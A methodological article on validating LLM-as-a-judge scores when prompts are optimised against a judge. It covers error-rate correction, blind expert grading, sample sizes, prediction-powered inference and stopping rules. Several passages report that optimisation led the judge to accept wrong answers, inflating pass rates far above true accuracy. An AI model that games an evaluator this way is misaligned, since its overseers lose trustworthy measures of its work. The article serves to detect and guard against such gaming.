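Correcting a judge's pass rate with error rates measured before training can greatly overstate accuracy. Before training, Zhou's judge accepted 96% of correct answers and 65% of wrong ones. After training, the pass rate was 94%. Correcting it with the earlier rates gives an accuracy of about 92%, but the true figure was 20%.

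Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar problem when comparing two models that had not been optimised for the judge. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but Mistral Large's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened that gap to 33.0 points (95% confidence interval 19.4 to 49.3).

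The judge was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when Gemma wrote them than when Qwen did. Fiedler measures this with *Youden's J*, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 and equals 0 when the judge accepts right and wrong answers equally often. J was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. In the fire-safety example, the search would lower J from 0.82 to 0.55. That drop would be a clear warning, but the developer can calculate the 0.55 only after experts have graded answers written under the new prompt.

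A shared correction can mislead even when two models have similar values of J. On mathematics questions, the difference in J between the two models was small enough to be due to chance, and their true accuracies were almost equal. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, and the interval for that gap excluded zero.

### Grading old and new answers blind

After the search, the developer draws questions at random from those set aside, generates an answer to each under both prompts, and gives the answers to experts in random order. Each expert should grade both answers to a question, ideally some time apart, so that the expert's strictness affects both prompts' grades equally. The sample has to be random because reviewing only the most improved answers would miss those that got worse.

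Hiding the names of the prompts may not be enough to blind the experts. If every new answer has headings and a checklist, they will soon recognise which answers came from the new prompt. Mixing in answers from other prompts helps, as does choosing experts who had no part in the search. Afterwards, the developer can ask the experts to guess which answers were new, to check how well the blinding worked.

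The comparison should show the experts' gain beside the judge's, both overall and at matched length. A simple way to match length is to add a third prompt, which is the original prompt plus a request for answers as long as the new ones. These are invented results for the engineer's assistant:

| Prompt | Average length | Judge accepts | Experts accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 words | 64% | 70% |
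| Original, asked for 400 words | 400 words | 78% | 72% |
| Winner of the search | 400 words | 85% | 61% |

Overall, the judge's pass rate rises by 21 points while the experts' falls by 9. When answers are matched for length, the judge's rises by 7 and the experts' falls by 11. Asking for longer answers therefore accounts for 14 of the judge's 21 points, but something else in the winning prompt made the answers worse.

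The third prompt increases the amount of grading by half. Comparing only the pairs whose old and new answers happen to be similar in length requires less grading, but these pairs may come from unusual questions, such as those on which the original prompt already produced long answers. Matching length also can't rule out other kinds of exploitation. In Zhou's experiments, the wrong answers that the judge accepted after training were shorter on average than those it had accepted before.

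*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a regression that can be used to analyse these comparisons together. It predicts each score from who graded the answer, which model wrote it and properties such as its length. A developer can replace "which model" with "which prompt". The important term is then the interaction between grader and prompt, which measures how much more the judge's scores rose than the experts' did. In the table, this difference is 21 − (−9) = 30 points.

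The regression can also include a separate effect for each expert and question, and gives a range of plausible values for every effect. Dubois and colleagues demonstrate it on simulated data, so their examples show how to use the method but not how well it works on real judges. HiBayES, the software that runs these regressions, was designed for data with several levels, such as repeated answers to the same question. The UK AI Security Institute warns that analyses that ignore this structure can over- or underestimate a model's abilities. For example, four answers to each of 50 questions usually provide less evidence than single answers to 200 questions.

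### How many pairs experts need to grade

Suppose experts mark each answer right or wrong, and the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a real gain at the usual 5% significance level. The number of questions needed depends on the gain and on how many questions change result, meaning that exactly one of the two answers is right:

pairs needed ≈ 7.85 × (share of questions that change − gain²) ÷ gain²

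If the new prompt corrects 12.5% of the answers and spoils 7.5%, the grade changes on 20% of questions and accuracy rises by 5 points, from 72% to 77%. To detect this gain, the developer needs 7.85 × (0.20 − 0.0025) ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 620 pairs of answers, or 1,240 grades.

| Gain to detect | Questions that change | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 10% | 306 |
| 5 points | 20% | 620 |
| 5 points | 30% | 934 |
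| 10 points | 20% | 149 |

Testing the two prompts on different questions would require about 1,190 answers from each, almost twice as many as testing them on the same questions. Thirty pairs would leave a margin of error of roughly 16 points either way, enough to detect a severe drop but not to confirm a 5-point gain.

These figures assume that the experts are always right. If each expert independently misjudges 10% of answers, a true gain of 5 points will look like 4 on average, and more questions will seem to switch between right and wrong, so the developer will need about 1,500 pairs.

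Taking the majority verdict of three experts on every answer would reduce the error rate to 2.8% and the number of pairs needed to about 810. But that would take about 4,900 grades, compared with 3,000 for single grading. To measure an average gain, it is therefore more efficient to grade more questions once and have a second expert grade a subset to estimate how often experts disagree. Three grades per answer make more sense when questions are scarce or individual verdicts matter.

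### Combining expert grades with judge scores

A developer can use fewer expert grades with *prediction-powered inference*, which *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes as combining a small labelled sample with predictions on a large unlabelled one. The judge scores every answer, and experts grade a random sample. The developer measures the difference between the judge's gain and the experts' gain on that sample, then corrects the judge's overall gain by that difference.

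Suppose the judge scores both answers to 2,500 questions and finds a gain of 8 points. On 400 questions that experts also graded, the judge finds a gain of 9 points and the experts find 2. The judge has overstated the gain by 7 points, so the estimate for all 2,500 questions is 8 − 7 = 1 point. Another way to write the same calculation is:

estimated gain = experts' gain on the sample + *w* × (judge's gain on all questions − judge's gain on the sample)

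With *w* = 1, this gives 2 + (8 − 9) = 1. A refinement called PPI++ estimates the best value of *w* from the data. If the judge's scores are of little use, *w* is near 0 and the estimate stays close to the experts' 2 points.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that the version with *w* = 1 is unbiased for yes/no verdicts, however small the sample. The sample must be drawn at random from the answers under test. If the developer reused grades from before the search, the method would fail in much the same way as the old calibration.

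The saving depends on how closely the judge follows the experts. Arawjo gives a formula for the number of expert grades that would provide the same precision without a judge:

effective sample = graded sample ÷ (1 − *r*² × (1 − graded sample ÷ all questions))

When two prompts are compared, *r* is the correlation across questions between the judge's score difference and the experts' score difference. If the judge scores both prompts' answers to all 2,500 questions, experts would need to grade about 410 pairs of answers when *r*² is 0.4, or 520 when it is 0.2, to match the precision of 620 pairs graded by experts alone. Arawjo recommends aiming for an *r*² of at least 0.4 and considers a judge not worth using if it is below 0.2.

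Landesberg's judge had a correlation of only 0.27 among answers to the same question. With a judge like that, *r*² would be about 0.07 and the developer would still need about 585 pairs.

Lee and colleagues found that using a judge, even with their own correction, can give a less precise estimate than using the same number of human verdicts alone. They tested seven judges on a public set of chatbot comparisons, and none was accurate enough to make the corrected estimate the more precise one.

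Correcting for the judge's bias can also reveal a gain that the raw scores miss. In an example with synthetic data, Arawjo imagines a student who adds plain-writing rules to an app's prompt. The rules improve the app's feedback by 1.5 points out of 25 but shorten it, and the judge favours length. Over 60 practice sessions, the judge scores the new prompt 0.08 points lower than the old one. The student grades the feedback from 15 of the sessions under both prompts. Correcting the judge's scores with these grades gives an estimated gain of 1.43 points, with a 95% interval from 0.53 to 2.32. A search guided by the raw scores would probably have discarded the better prompt.

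The judge in that example agreed closely with the student (intraclass correlation 0.83). Arawjo's simulations confirm that high agreement doesn't make a significance test on raw scores safe. In one, a judge with a kappa of 0.81 still led to false positives about 37% of the time instead of 5%. For scores on a 1-to-5 scale, the risk of false positives was highest between 0.80 and 0.90 on several measures of agreement. One likely reason is that a consistent judge has little random error, so even a small bias towards one prompt becomes statistically significant.

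### What to report

Recent guidance largely agrees on what a report should contain. Arawjo asks for the judge's exact version, prompt and settings, how the developer chose the answers for human grading, how the graders worked and how well they agreed. The report should also give the judge's correlation with the graders, the corrected result with its confidence interval, and the effective sample size. Fiedler adds the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model compared, and the sources of chance variation that the interval covers. If these figures look bad, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than switching to whichever correction gives the most favourable result.

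Arawjo recommends at least 30 human grades per condition and treats 15 as the minimum. These numbers are meant to make the correction work acceptably, but it may still miss a small gain. Arawjo also warns against using the bootstrap, which calculates confidence intervals by resampling the data, on sets of fewer than 100 items, because the intervals are usually too narrow.

A developer might report, "On 620 randomly chosen unseen questions, the share of fixes that experts accepted rose from 72% to 77% (95% interval for the gain: 1.5 to 8.5 points). The judge's pass rate rose by 12 points." Readers can then see that the answers probably improved and that the judge's pass rate overstated the improvement.

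### What cheaper checks can detect

Few developers can afford 1,240 expert grades for every prompt they try. Cheaper checks can eliminate bad prompts first, but each detects only certain problems.

| Check | Can detect | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh questions, same judge | A prompt that won by luck or that fits only the old questions | A bias that raises scores on new questions too |
| Held-out judge | A bias that only the first judge has | Wrong answers that both judges accept |
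| Executable tests | Fixes that don't work, however convincing | Poor explanations, and faults that the tests don't cover |
| Hidden answer keys | Wrong final answers | Bad reasoning behind a right answer, and correct answers that the key omits |
| Reading the winning prompt | Explicit tricks, false statements and missing requirements | Reasonable-looking instructions that make answers worse |

Reading the prompt costs almost nothing, so it should come first.

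Choosing a held-out judge that disagreed with the first judge before the search gives little protection. Zhou's training produced 255 new cases in which judges from three model families all accepted the answer. In 117 of them, none of the three had accepted it before training.

Tests and answer keys are the strongest of the checks that need little expert time. Zhou took his key from the dataset's solutions, kept it out of every prompt and never used it in training. The developer of the engineer's assistant could do something similar with old incidents whose causes are known. A program would apply each recommended fix to a copy of the faulty service, run the copy under load and record whether memory still grows. This test would reject answer B without an expert having to review it. The main limitation is that incidents with a known cause and a repeatable test may be easier than the problems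 engineers bring to the assistant.

If the tests cover everything in the definition of a good answer, they can replace the experts. Otherwise, passing them is a reason to go on to expert grading.

### When to stop

Before the search starts, the developer should set a maximum number of rounds and decide how often to test the leading prompt against the hidden key. If the judge's score keeps rising but accuracy on the key has stopped improving for two or three tests, the developer should stop and go back to the prompt that did best on the key.

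A small drop in accuracy on the key need not end the search, because it may be due to chance. If the key has 200 questions and 20% of them change result between two prompts, the difference in accuracy has a margin of error of about 6 points. Choosing the best of many prompts by their results on the key also makes the winner look more accurate than it is, so the final comparison needs questions that were not used to choose it.

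The developer should also fix the number of expert-graded pairs in advance. If the developer tests the result after each of five equal batches and stops as soon as it is significant at the 5% level, the chance of a false positive rises to about 14%. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* points out that most work on prediction-powered inference for AI evaluation also assumes that earlier results don't affect which items people label next. Some methods allow for such choices, but the developer has to use one from the beginning.

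A sensible rule is to adopt the new prompt only if the whole confidence interval for the gain in experts' grades is above zero. A developer who wants the new prompt for another reason, such as lower cost, could instead set the largest acceptable loss beforehand and require the interval to exclude any larger loss. If the judge's score rose but the experts' grades fell, the next search should restart from the baseline prompt with a repaired judge, because the winning prompt may contain other instructions that exploit the old judge.

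### When to validate again

The expert comparison applies to one pair of prompts, one task model and one mix of questions. Each kind of change requires different work:

- **A new judge or judge prompt.** The developer can run it on the saved answers and compare its scores with the existing expert grades. If the new judge guides another search, the winning prompt needs a comparison of its own.
- **A new task model.** The same prompt may produce quite different answers from a new model, so experts need to grade a new sample from both prompts.
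- **A new mix of questions.** If the types of question are the same but their proportions have changed, the developer can recalculate the average from the existing grades. New types of question need new grades.
- **A further round of search.** A change to the task prompt can introduce a new way to exploit the judge, so earlier grades don't validate the new version.

A change in the mix of questions can reverse the result. Suppose a new prompt gains 10 points on memory faults but loses 5 on security questions. If 80% of questions are about memory and the rest are about security, the overall gain is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7 points. If the share of memory questions later falls to 30%, the gain becomes 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 5 = −0.5 points.

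Providers sometimes update a model without changing its name, so the developer should also keep a small set of answers with saved scores and regularly rerun the judge on them. A shift in the scores would show that the judge had changed, but not whether it got better or worse.

### When experts disagree

Averaging the experts' results can hide disagreement about whether the new prompt helped. If three experts grade the same questions and find gains of 8, 6 and −2 points, the average gain is 4. A confidence interval that accounts only for the choice of questions might exclude zero even though one expert thinks the answers got worse. The developer should report all three results and say that two of the three experts found an improvement.

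The next step is to find out what the experts disagree about. If they agree on which fixes work but not on which explanations are clear, the developer can claim only a gain in working fixes. If they disagree about the fixes, running the code may settle the matter. For questions with no such test, another expert who doesn't know which prompt produced the answer can review the disputed cases.

Experts may still disagree about some answers, particularly in fields such as law, where *BenGER* treats expert grades as a range of plausible assessments instead of a single correct one. The developer can then calculate the gain under the best and worst assumptions about the disputed answers. Suppose experts agree that 70% of the old prompt's answers are right and dispute another 10%, while they agree that 74% of the new prompt's answers are right and dispute another 14%. The old prompt's accuracy is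 between 70% and 80%, and the new prompt's is between 74% and 88%. The gain could be anything from −6 to +18 points, so these grades don't show that the new prompt is better, however much the judge's score has risen.
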